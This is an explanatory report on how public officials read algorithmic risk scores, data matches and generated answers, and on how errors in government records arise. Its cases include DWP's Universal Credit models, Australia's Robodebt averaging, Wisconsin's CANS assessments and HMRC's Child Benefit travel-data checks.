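# How well civil servants can interpret algorithmic recommendations and judge the data behind them

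## What officials are asked to do when an algorithm advises them

Governments have long used computers to calculate taxes and pay benefits, and many now also use them to advise their staff. The software processes stored records and gives an official a score, flag, category, suggested action or written answer, and the official decides what to do. Any such output is an algorithmic recommendation. Some recommendations come from machine-learning models, which estimate patterns from past cases. Others come from rules written by people, such as one that flags every claim where two income figures differ.

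A human official usually remains responsible for the decision, because the law often requires it and because an official can find out things about a person that no database holds. There are exceptions. In February 2026 Andrew Western, a minister at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), said in a written answer that the department uses automated decision-making in some areas and tells claimants how to ask for a human review (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

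Keeping a person in charge protects the public only if that person can tell when a recommendation is wrong. Officials differ in their training, the time they have for each case and what they see on their screens, so nobody can assume that every official can do this.

### Four kinds of recommendation

A risk score is a number or category that estimates, from past records, how likely a stated outcome is for a person or case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect have used one since 2016. A model uses county records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater estimated chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, not a greater chance that the caller is right. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator.

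A data match links records in two datasets that appear to concern the same person. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, lists data-matching systems among the tools that DWP uses. In benefits work, a match often flags a discrepancy, such as a difference between the income on a claim and the income in another government file. The flag does not give a probability, and the official has to find out whether the discrepancy has an innocent cause.

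Some systems use categories to determine which services people can get. From 2014 to 2019, Polish labour offices gave unemployed people a questionnaire, and software sorted each person into one of three profiles. Each profile allowed some kinds of help and ruled out others, so an official who accepted the profile also accepted those limits. In other systems, the category is only one step in a longer decision. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* describes a tool that matches medical conditions in claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. An agent then reviews the case and decides on the award. The tool had handled more than 780,000 cases since July 2020, and 87% of its predictions were correct. If that rate held throughout, agents had roughly 100,000 wrong matches to find.

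The newest kind of algorithmic advice is the generated answer. A British government team built an assistant called Caddy with the charity Citizens Advice. An adviser types in a client's question, a language model drafts a reply from trusted web pages, and a supervisor checks the draft before the adviser relies on it. The draft has no score to interpret, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, so the official has to check the underlying rule to tell them apart.

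### One case from record to decision

Ruth, an invented claimant, receives Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. She also used to receive Carer's Allowance, which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts as income when it works out a Universal Credit payment. DWP holds a file on her for each benefit.

Ruth supplied much of the information in the Universal Credit file. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) notes that DWP relies on claimants to provide timely and accurate information, particularly when their circumstances change. Suppose Ruth reported that her Carer's Allowance ended in March, but a clerk typed May. An official can notice the error by comparing the entry with Ruth's original message, but not from the entry alone.

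Software then joins the two files using Ruth's National Insurance number, name and date of birth. It can make a linkage error by attaching a stranger's Carer's Allowance record to Ruth or by failing to find her own. A mismatched birth date, or an address in a town where she has never lived, would reveal the mistake, provided the official can see both records and not just the joined result.

Officials next assess the output, a flag for undeclared benefit income. The flag may be wrong even when both records are correct and correctly linked, for example because the rule compares this month's claim with payments from last winter. To catch that error, an official needs to know what the rule compares.

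The last chance comes when the caseworker contacts Ruth. She may explain that the payment was a late lump sum for months before her claim began. The recommendation then does not fit her situation, even though nothing on the screen was strictly false. The caseworker changes the award, asks for proof or closes the matter, and the decision goes into the file, which the next match or model will use.

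DWP estimates that one fault of this general kind, overlooking income from other benefits, led to £62 million of overpayments in 2025–26, counting only the benefits it sampled that year. DWP attributes some of these cases to claimants who declared the income wrongly. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that these are official errors, because the department's own records already show which other benefits a person receives. The person handling the claim may not have had those records in front of them.

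### Reading the output and judging the data

Ruth's case requires two skills. The first is interpreting the output, which means knowing which outcome a score refers to, what a flag compares, how often such recommendations are wrong and what the system leaves out. The second is judging the data behind it, which means asking whether the records belong to this person, whether they are accurate and current, and whether data gathered for one purpose are suitable for how they are now being used.

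Officials learn to interpret recommendations and to judge data in different places, and training in one skill does little to improve the other. A caseworker with fifteen years in benefits may know that employers often file wages late, that claimants misread a certain question on the form and that one office enters dates badly. The caseworker may still take "high risk" to mean "probably guilty". A newly hired graduate with some statistics will not make that mistake, and may correctly explain what a probability means for a group of similar cases without knowing that the income data behind it are two months old.

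Officials need access to the relevant information as much as the ability to use it. However skilled they are, they cannot interpret a score that the screen does not show, or judge the data behind a score if the system displays only the number. When the system generates a written answer instead of a score, interpreting the output means recognising that confident wording is no measure of accuracy. Judging the data means opening the cited guidance, checking its date and asking whether it covers the client's circumstances.

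### Who sees which errors

DWP's system for Universal Credit advances shows how an organisation can divide the evidence among its staff. An advance is money that a new claimant can request before the first regular payment. According to Counsel, the department trained a model on past fraudulent claims for advances to give each claimant a risk score, and staff review claims that score above a threshold.

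DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of whether the system treats groups fairly, describes what happens after the model refers a request for an advance. A frontline employee reviews all the available and relevant information and approves or declines the request. The employee gets no risk rating and is not told that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in referrals from a randomly chosen control group, a step it describes as a guard against human bias. These caseworkers therefore practise only the skill of judging the data. They can spot a forged document or a mistaken entry in the claim before them, but they cannot tell whether the model refers too many people of a certain age. They also do not see most of the requests that the model wrongly passed, because DWP automatically approves requests that no fraud control flags.

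A supervisor who oversees a dozen caseworkers can compare how they treat similar claims, and can see complaints and overturned decisions that the original caseworker may never hear about. Repeated reversals involving the same kind of record are a sign of a problem that no one could detect from a single file.

Analysts work with totals. For advances requested in 2024–25, DWP analysts compared how often the model referred different groups and how often staff refused payment after a referral. The model was more likely to refer claimants aged 16 to 34 than those aged 35 to 44, the comparison group, and those referrals were also more likely to be correct. It also referred other age groups more often than the comparison group, but a smaller share of those referrals were correct. It referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused the two groups at equivalent rates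 after referral. The department concluded that the model was working less well than expected for some groups and decided to retrain it. It kept the model running because it judged the concerns about discrimination minimal.

That measurement has a weakness because DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses the payment, so an employee who wrongly turns away an honest claimant improves the model's apparent performance. Analysts cannot detect this from the decisions alone; somebody has to recheck the evidence in a sample of files. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the analysts could test, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions.

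Managers who design the process choose the threshold, the screen layout and the number of staff who use it. The evidence they receive is mostly about workload and savings. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that, over three years, agents had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model identified as high-risk, directly saving less than £5 million. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, in Civil Service World, described these as the first public figures on the tool's impact. They are small compared with the 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, that the department paid in 2024–25, and they do not show how many of the 7,000 rejections were correct. Managers can also decide who checks the system. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Neil Couling, a DWP director general, had promised MPs that analysts outside the teams running the model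 would oversee the bias analyses.

### Following a recommendation and departing from it

An override is an official's decision to depart from a recommendation, whether or not that decision is right. If Ruth's caseworker dismisses a mistaken flag, that is a corrective override. Dismissing a correct flag is also an override, but it adds an error.

Automation bias is following a computed recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a letter in Ruth's file shows that her Carer's Allowance ended in March. A caseworker shows automation bias by cutting her payment because of the flag without opening the letter, or by reading the letter and trusting the flag more. If the letter never reached the department and the caseworker could not have learned the truth, the result is just as bad for Ruth, but it is not automation bias. The remedy in that case is to fix the data, not the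 caseworker's habits.

Selective adherence means following a recommendation more readily when it fits what one already believes. A caseworker who thinks young men often cheat might accept a flag against a young man at once but look hard for an innocent explanation when the claimant is an older woman. Each decision can look reasonable on its own, so the pattern shows up only when someone compares many of them. This is one reason supervisors and analysts may see it before the caseworker does.

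Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct recommendations. It can develop through experience. For example, after a week of false flags, an official may stop reading flags closely and miss a correct one, and so fail to stop an overpayment while it is still small. The claimant may later have to pay the money back.

These terms fit poorly when the official never sees a recommendation. A DWP employee who approves a high-risk advance has disagreed with the model without knowing it, which would be odd to call an override. Hiding the score also means the employee can't defer to it, but it may not remove the model's influence altogether, because a case sent for review already looks like one that somebody had reason to doubt.

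### The Universal Credit test of 2026

DWP is now trying a model on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review. The reviews check that people are getting the correct amount of Universal Credit, and a claim at risk of being incorrect may involve too much money, too little, or fraud, according to *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the advice organisation Welfare Benefits Unit. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), who interviewed 22 people after a review, report in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* that the programme has grown quickly since 2022 and that millions of claimants will go through it in the coming years.

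In December 2024 Western told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select these cases (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). On 19 November 2026, however, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, while staff made all the decisions. Researchers warned that some claimants could lose out.

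On 9 October, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures. It said that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and listed Targeted Case Reviews separately, as a check on accuracy.

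The October answer and the November report are compatible only because of the word "directly". A model can choose a claim for an accuracy check, an official can find something suspicious during the check, and an investigation can follow. The official's judgement is then the only step between the model's selection and an accusation of fraud. The value of that judgement depends partly on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who knows why the model picked a claim can test that reason against the file, but may give it too much credit. The advances staff see neither the score nor the reason, so they have to examine the whole claim afresh.

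## How errors enter government records and reach the recommendation

An official who examines a claim afresh still depends on what claimants, earlier staff and computer systems recorded. An error entered in the file passes into the recommendation, and often into the evidence the official would use to check it.

*The Government Data Quality Framework* (2020), from the Government Data Quality Hub, gives British civil servants common terms for these faults. It lists six dimensions of data quality and illustrates them with school records.

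| Dimension | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the file hold every record and every essential value? | A school has 300 pupils but emergency phone numbers for only 294. |
| Uniqueness | Does each person have just one record? | A school with 500 current and former pupils has 501 records, because Fred Smith also appears as Freddy. |
| Consistency | Do the values agree with each other? | A pupil has the same date of birth in the register and in the database. |
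| Timeliness | Are the data recent enough for this use? | A parent's new number takes three days to reach the database, and the school's limit is two. |
| Validity | Is the value in the expected range and format? | An application form for primary school rejects any age outside 4 to 11. |
| Accuracy | Does the value match reality? | An American parent writes 8 September as 09/08, and the school reads it as 9 August. |

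The school admitted the American parent's child, who was too young under its rule that pupils be five before 31 August. A computer can easily reject a birth date in the year 2090, but the form passed the validity check because 9 August is a possible date. To find the mistake, somebody had to compare the entry with a birth certificate or ask the parent.

Caseworkers can see a blank field on the screen, and they may find a duplicate record if they happen to search under another spelling, but they can't tell by looking at an income figure whether it is correct or merely plausible.

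### Right for one task and wrong for the next

The framework sums up data quality as "fitness for purpose" and warns that the same data are unlikely to suit every purpose equally well. Suppose a housing office stamps each application with the date it arrived. That date is right for deciding who is next in the queue. But an analyst who treats it as the date people lost their homes would see a false surge in homelessness on Mondays, when the office opens the weekend's post.

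Data producers sometimes accept a weakness deliberately. In 2018 the Office for National Statistics began publishing monthly estimates of Britain's economic output, giving up some accuracy to release them sooner. Best Practice and Impact, which adapts the six dimensions to administrative data (data that offices collect to run a service), mentions users who want figures for smaller areas than the data can support.

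People who build algorithms for government usually start from existing records, so they often don't know what an entry meant to the person who recorded it. For example, the clerk who stamped a date on a housing form knew what the date meant, but an official who receives a score based on it five years later may have nobody to ask.

### How ordinary work produces wrong records

Many entries become wrong without anyone making a mistake. A claimant moves house, a child leaves school or a job ends, and the file stays as it was. Backlogs make this worse, since the payment system may still be using the old information after the claimant's letter has arrived.

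New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) wrongly cut the main or supplementary benefits of 14,450 people because of a processing backlog. *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), from the Public Service Association, the union for the ministry's staff, takes this figure from the ministry's internal review. Automatic emails warning people that their payments would stop then led more of them to contact staff who were already behind. The Otago Daily Times gave the cost in its headline, *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* (2026). The union blames the loss of more than 700 jobs, almost a tenth of the workforce. It has an interest in that explanation, but the internal review also described higher review workloads than expected.

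Deleting entries automatically after a set time does not solve the problem of outdated records, because some old entries are still true. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian inquiry into unlawful benefit debts, recommended that the benefits agency remove any feature that lets a marker of a person's vulnerability expire automatically. It said staff should speak to the person before removing the marker.

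Other records are accurate but incomplete. A police database may show an arrest while the decision to drop the charges is in the prosecutor's files. Britain's tax authority had records of some families leaving the country but not of their return, so it stopped their child benefit even though they were back at home. An official who checks whether the arrest or departure happened will find that it did, and may not look for what the record leaves out.

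Staff also choose wrong codes. When MSD refuses a Special Needs Grant, emergency help for people with no other way to cover a cost, an employee selects the reason from a set of categories. 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026) reported that the ministry had given that reason for refusing help with food more than 8,000 times in six years, and increasingly often, according to documents released under New Zealand's freedom of information law. Graham Allpress, an MSD manager, replied that some categories apply only to certain payments and that staff had picked the wrong one. He said this did not mean the decisions were incorrect, and that it had happened in 0.094% of more than 8.5 million applications.

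That percentage understates the problem for anyone studying why people are refused food grants, because the 8.5 million includes every application that staff processed. The miscoded cases must be a larger share of the food applications they refused. Allpress may be right that many of the refusals were sound, but nobody can tell from the code. A model trained on these refusal reasons would treat thousands of requests for food as requests for something inessential. A validity check would not catch the error, because the code is valid for other payments. A form that offered staff only the reasons that apply to food would have prevented the error.

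Definitions also change, often without any note in the older records. Suppose a job centre records a claimant who phones in as having missed the appointment, then from April counts the call as attendance. Recorded missed appointments fall sharply, although nobody is behaving differently. A model trained on the earlier years will treat a missed appointment as a sign that the claimant has lost touch, even though half of those people had phoned the office. The Government Data Quality Hub names system changes as a source of inconsistent data and asks departments to warn users before changing a process. An official who was there in April can warn users from memory, but only while still in the job.

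### When a score sets a payment

People also adjust figures when something they care about depends on them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at a private non-profit agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. Saxena sat in on 80 team meetings and then interviewed 20 staff, most of them experienced supervisors and consultants.

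Caseworkers at the agency use what foster parents tell them about a child to fill in a 104-item assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). Its designers meant it to help professionals form a shared understanding of a child and plan care. An algorithm now also uses the same answers to calculate which mental health services the child should get, the level of foster home from 1 to 5, and the rate the state pays the foster parents.

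Once money depended on the answers, caseworkers exaggerated children's needs so that foster families would get enough to carry on. They did this because good foster homes are scarce and repeated moves are bad for children. Many also thought the basic rate was too low. Some foster parents pressured them too; one supervisor described parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and now regarded that as their standard rate. New caseworkers learned from older ones how to raise the scores without attracting attention.

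Staff changed scores for other reasons too. If the algorithm recommended a residential centre that was full, they altered the answers until it recommended a group home or foster home with a free place, even one poorly equipped for the child. One consultant described a child who became severely depressed every year around the holidays, when a foster parent had to give up work to provide care. CANS covers behaviour over the past 30 days and has no place for a predictable crisis, so staff edited the scores in advance. The edited form was a false record of the previous month, but it was probably a better guide to what the child would need in December than an honest one.

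The payment rule would still be flawed if everybody answered truthfully, because staff repeat the assessment every six months and the payment falls when a child's behaviour improves. Foster parents who take a child to therapy and football practice can end up with half the rate of those who do very little.

Saxena and Guha conclude that the data no longer reflect the children's true mental health needs. They do not measure how many scores staff changed or by how much, and only two of the people they interviewed were case managers, so the size of the distortion is unknown even at this one agency. Their account of why scores were changed is still plausible, because people in different jobs described the practice and each had an understandable motive.

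A caseworker who raised a score knows to discount it, but a colleague who inherits the case does not, nor does an analyst who uses thousands of such scores to train the next model. It would help both of them most to learn that CANS sets a payment, which is a fact about how the scores are used rather than about statistics.

The same agency used a second tool, called 7ei, in which a team discusses seven aspects of a family's recovery from trauma, scores them together and tracks the scores over time. Case notes are linked to the scores, so a director can see why a score changed. Staff spoke much more favorably of this tool. The agency used 7ei to follow cases rather than to calculate payments, but it had also invested heavily in training and meetings around the tool, so the lack of a link to payments may explain only part of the difference.

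### Joining the wrong people

Unlike the faults described so far, which occur within one set of records, linkage errors occur when software joins two sets. Some people change their names when they marry, clerks transpose digits, and offices spell foreign names differently, so the software needs a rule for how much two records can differ and still count as a match.

A linking rule can be judged by its precision, the share of the links it makes that are correct, and its recall, the share of the true links that it finds. For example, a benefits office might have 10,000 claimants, 4,000 of whom also appear in a wage file. The office could first try a loose rule, which accepts near matches on name and date of birth, and then a strict one.

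| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Links made | 3,750 | 3,200 |
| Correct links | 3,600 | 3,184 |
| False matches | 150 | 16 |
| Missed matches | 400 | 816 |
| Precision | 3,600 ÷ 3,750 = 96% | 3,184 ÷ 3,200 = 99.5% |
| Recall | 3,600 ÷ 4,000 = 90% | 3,184 ÷ 4,000 = 79.6% |

The strict rule links fewer claimants to other people's wages, but it misses twice as many people who do have wages on file. Which rule is better depends on how the match is used. False matches are the greater harm if a match leads to an accusation, but if someone needs a match to prove a right to free school meals, a missed one leaves a child without lunch.

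A precision of 96% can mislead the official who handles the flags, because false matches can make up a much larger share of the flags than of the links. Suppose the office flags every linked claimant whose declared income differs from the wage file, and that 5% of correctly linked claimants have such a difference. The loose rule then produces 180 flags about the right people. It also produces nearly 150 flags from its 150 false matches, because a stranger's wages will almost never agree with what the claimant declared. Of about 330 flags, then, about 150 (45%) concern somebody else's wages. Under the strict rule, the figure is about 16 in 175, or 9%.

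Precision is fairly simple to measure, because staff can check a sample of links by hand. Recall is harder to measure, because they have to look for links that the software missed. Averages also don't show which groups have more errors. For example, a rule that requires the same surname in both files will miss more married women than single men.

### Robodebt: accurate records and the wrong question

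In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials could calculate a false debt from accurate records matched to the right person. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme under several names from early 2015, when it began as a pilot, until late 2019, according to the department's successor, Services Australia. The department compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax figures the department used covered much longer periods, commonly a whole year. When a difference between the two figures remained unexplained, staff or software spread the tax figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

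Mina, an invented claimant, earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other sixteen fortnights of the tax year, in which she earns nothing. She declares all this correctly, and her employer correctly tells the tax office that she earned $13,000 that year. Dividing $13,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives $500, so Mina appears to have earned $500 in every fortnight, including the sixteen in which she declared zero.

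Suppose, for simplicity, that Mina's benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. At $500 a fortnight, it would fall by ($500 − $150) × 0.5 = $175. Over sixteen fortnights, that adds up to a calculated debt of $2,800, although Mina owes nothing.

Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned a steady $500 all year. The method works for people with regular wages, which many people on benefits do not have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, points out that students fare especially badly because the academic year does not match the tax year.

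The department had been matching tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. In the older system, a discrepancy only started an inquiry. Each year staff chose about 20,000 files in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer when the wages were paid. Any of these steps could have cleared Mina. Under Robodebt, the tax figure became the main evidence of what a person had earned, and officers no longer routinely made inquiries before the department raised a debt.

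The number of cases explains the attraction. Self-Employed Australia quotes the Royal Commission's report, which puts the number of possible overpayments for matching at 866,857 over three tax years. At 20,000 a year, compliance officers would have needed 43 years to review them.

Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023). The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019 and reduced the averaged debts to zero in 2020, according to the commission. By then it had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) reported.

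Some staff saw the problem early. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts how Colleen Taylor, who worked for the department, began to fear in February 2017 that others were misleading its head, Kathryn Campbell. She emailed Campbell that there had been "a very dramatic change" in how compliance staff assessed income and calculated debts. Averaging continued for more than two and a half years afterwards. Also in February 2017, researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, began to examine how accurate the tax data were. The commission found their report of limited use because the data given to the researchers contained an error.

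Doubts like Taylor's were unlikely to change the scheme. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, reported that a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that senior leaders in the department intimidated staff, and that people there often saw criticism as an obstacle to carrying out government policy. Some of the information that reached ministers was also false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) concluded that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by intentionally misleading officers of another department in 2015 as they prepared the proposal for Cabinet.

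The Royal Commission's recommendations are therefore largely about listening to frontline staff. It recommended that the benefits agency consult them when it designs a programme, and that managers have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback. It also wanted senior executives to spend time in frontline jobs. It asked the two agencies to document every step of their data-matching programmes, and asked officials who propose savings to record the sources behind their assumptions. Better training in statistics would have helped some of the people who ran Robodebt, but Taylor already understood what was wrong.

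### How faults come to light

The person a record describes is often the first to know that it is wrong. Mina, for example, remembers which months she worked. But she can complain only if she learns what the department relied on, and her complaint will correct only her own case unless somebody counts complaints and looks for a pattern. In New Zealand, thousands of people had reason to object when the ministry called food inessential, but the pattern did not become public until six years later, when a reporter asked for the documents.

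Appeals have more force, because a tribunal can examine the evidence and reject the method. But a ruling may affect only one debt, since an agency can lose a case, cancel the debt and keep using the same calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officers. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security.

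Reconciliation, which means comparing two sets of records that should agree, can begin without a complaint from a claimant. It will show when the wage file and the claim differ, but not which is wrong.

Auditors can look at a whole system, but most of the recent audits in this area examine how governments manage data and do not count wrong entries. The Government Data Quality Hub reports that in 2019 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that British departments were failing to treat data as an asset, and that officials were so used to poor data that they routinely worked around it. That habit can protect claimants when experienced staff make the decisions, but not when a model uses a field that staff know to ignore.

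The Australian state of Victoria has a standard intended to get agencies to write such knowledge down. Agencies must prepare a quality management plan and a statement of the data's strengths, weaknesses and proper use for each critical data asset, meaning a collection whose loss or damage would seriously harm an agency or the public. The state's auditor-general checked ten departments and the police and found that none fully met the standard and only five had a clear, documented way of deciding which of their data were critical (VAGO, *Quality of Victoria's Critical Data Assets*, 2025).

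The Department of Health did best, producing quality statements for 13 of its 30 critical assets, but five of those did not describe the quality. That leaves eight usable statements across eleven agencies. The auditors did not test the data itself, so the records may be better than the paperwork indicates. In most cases, an official in Victoria who wants to know a dataset's weaknesses will still find no documentation of them. All eleven agencies accepted the recommendation to manage the risks to data quality more systematically.

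EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) found a similar gap between rules and practice. Public audit institutions from twelve countries, led by Israel's, worked from May 2024 to December 2025 to compare how ready governments are to use AI. All ten countries that answered the question had a formal policy on sharing data between ministries, but only five had a national data strategy. Six of eight said legal and governance constraints hindered sharing, and five of eight cited incompatible systems or data that were not ready for use. Only 27% of respondents mentioned governance and traceability among the principles of their sharing policies. Without traceability, a caseworker who doubts an entry cannot follow it back to the office that made it. These figures come from 8 to 11 governments describing their own arrangements, and they do not show how often shared records are wrong.

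The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers January to November 2025 and examines AI systems rather than the province's databases, but it contains one clear case of unsuitable data. Ontario bought a service that uses facial recognition to confirm people's identity before they can use government services online. The province's own rules require testing on representative data. The vendor had tested the system on 214 people in 2022 and acknowledged in its own report that the group was too small. A 2023 test of whether the system could detect fakes included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

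The ministry in charge did not challenge either report. It has since told the auditors that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it with more diverse users and giving people the option of going to an office. Staff in those offices will meet some of the people whom the system failed to recognise. Few staff are likely to have had much preparation for judging whether the person or the software is at fault. By August 2025, 1,800 of the province's 55,000 public servants (3%) had taken its voluntary course on the responsible use of AI.

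## How a second source of data catches errors in the first

An official who cannot tell whether a record is right can compare it with one that a different office collected for a different purpose. This works best when errors in the two records would have different causes. An airline's passenger list and an employer's payroll share almost no causes of error, so if the list suggests that someone has moved to Spain but the payroll shows them still earning wages in Leeds every month, they have probably not moved.

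HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, made this comparison in 2024, dropped it in 2025 and brought it back a few months later. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives results for each stage, so readers can estimate how much the comparison was worth.

### What the travel records leave out

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying people for years after they leave. In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, which is in charge of Britain's borders, about using travel records to find these people.

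Those records consist mainly of Advance Passenger Information, which airlines, ferry companies and Channel Tunnel rail operators must send to the Home Office before a journey. They show what a passenger intended to do, so someone who falls ill and cancels on the day of the flight can look like someone who left. Britain does not collect border-control data on departures, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its records of arrivals.

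HMRC gave the Home Office claimants' names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office then told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer. At first the match used only flight data, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry could appear never to have come back.

Families in Northern Ireland had a particular problem because the Home Office could miss their return from a trip abroad. Suppose a family flies from Belfast to Spain, flies back to Dublin because the fare is lower, and drives home. The Home Office records the departure but not the return, because the flight to Dublin lands in another country and nobody collects passenger details at the land border.

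HMRC knew about many of these gaps. The Home Office had advised it that travel data were only a starting point for further enquiries and could not establish where a person lived.

### What the payroll check did in the pilot

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office flagged 4,262 of them as possibly absent from Britain. Before contacting anyone, experienced compliance staff searched the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the person had kept working in Britain during or after the supposed absence. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that the whole team had 15 investigators.

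Staff had to use judgement to read the payroll. A pension from a former employer appears in the system but does not show that the recipient works in Britain. Company directors and employees of international firms can stay on the payroll while living abroad. They also had to decide what a gap in someone's wages meant.

Of every 100 matches, HMRC staff removed about 12 because of the payroll check and 2 for other reasons, such as a claimant's death. They opened enquiries into the remaining 86 and found 61% of those claimants ineligible, or about 53 of the original 100. The National Audit Office reports the same 2,245 ineligible claimants as 54% of the matches investigated, because it includes the matches removed by the payroll check but leaves out those removed for other reasons.

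HMRC was pleased with the result because only half of its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error. It estimated that the pilot prevented about £15 million in wrong payments.

In the same figures, the matches included 1,938 people who were entitled to the benefit, and the payroll check identified only 527 of them, or 27%. The other 1,411 had to prove their entitlement after HMRC had suspended their payments. PAYE does not cover self-employed people or parents without a job. The lack of a recent payslip is therefore poor evidence that a claimant has left Britain, even though having one is good evidence that they are still there.

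### How HMRC weakened its own check

HMRC planned to expand the work in 2025 with staff who had done compliance work on tax credits, an older benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided that the payroll check was too complicated for beginners. They moved it to the end of the enquiry, after a family would already have lost its payments and received a demand for evidence.

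Families also found it harder to supply that evidence. HMRC wanted more information from people who might still qualify under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union, so it sent a new form to everyone whose trip had been to the European Economic Area. The new form had 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot. HMRC did not test it or consult its own customer service specialists.

The third change was unplanned. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office's new match covered five years. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as before, so HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun. The longer period brought in parents who had been abroad before the child in question was born.

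HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August, then quickly increased the number from the middle of September. Calls from worried claimants rose in early October. According to *Child Benefit* (Dan Tomlinson, 2026), a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, HMRC discovered in the middle of that month what removing the check had done. It still opened more than 5,000 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the most in any week. It stopped opening them at the end of October, after suspending payments to 23,794 claimants.

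### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

The National Audit Office put both stages on the same footing by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check cleared.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
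| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's 61% can't be compared directly with the rollout's 38%, because only the rollout figure includes people whom the payroll check had cleared. Without them, the rollout's rate would be 9,010 out of 18,467, or 49%. The change in when staff made the check therefore accounts for about half of the apparent fall.

The rest is harder to explain, and the National Audit Office warns that the changes in process make direct comparison difficult. HMRC's first explanation was that, after the trouble started, it let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. The auditors think this probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also said its hurried payroll check was less thorough than the pilot's and favoured the claimant. If so, some of the people it cleared were not entitled to the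 money. The longer search period may also have mattered, since it could pick up families who had lived abroad for a while and long since returned.

Errors may also have occurred in the other direction. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so those counted as ineligible in both stages may include families who were living in Britain but missed the letter.

The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that at least 63% of cases were legitimate by the end of November and 71% by the end of December. Monthly figures in a September 2026 letter from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), work out much lower, at 45% and 54% of all the enquiries. The article probably used figures that HMRC later withdrew. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026)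 records that HMRC corrected its earlier data in March after more quality assurance. Timing cannot explain the difference, because 71% would be nearly 17,000 families, more than HMRC ever found eligible.

Timing did distort another figure, the share of closed cases that ended in a finding of ineligibility. That share was 8% at the end of December and 41% two months later. Eligible families tended to answer quickly, and most of the findings of ineligibility came in January and February.

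A smaller discrepancy remains in the April figures. The auditors counted 9,010 ineligible claimants, while Marks gives about 9,500. The auditors treated 507 cases as undecided because HMRC had reopened them at the claimants' request, and adding those back gives Marks's figure. By 27 July, HMRC had found about 14,400 of the claimants eligible and 9,300, or 39%, ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. The best count of families who lost payments they were entitled to is therefore about 14,400.

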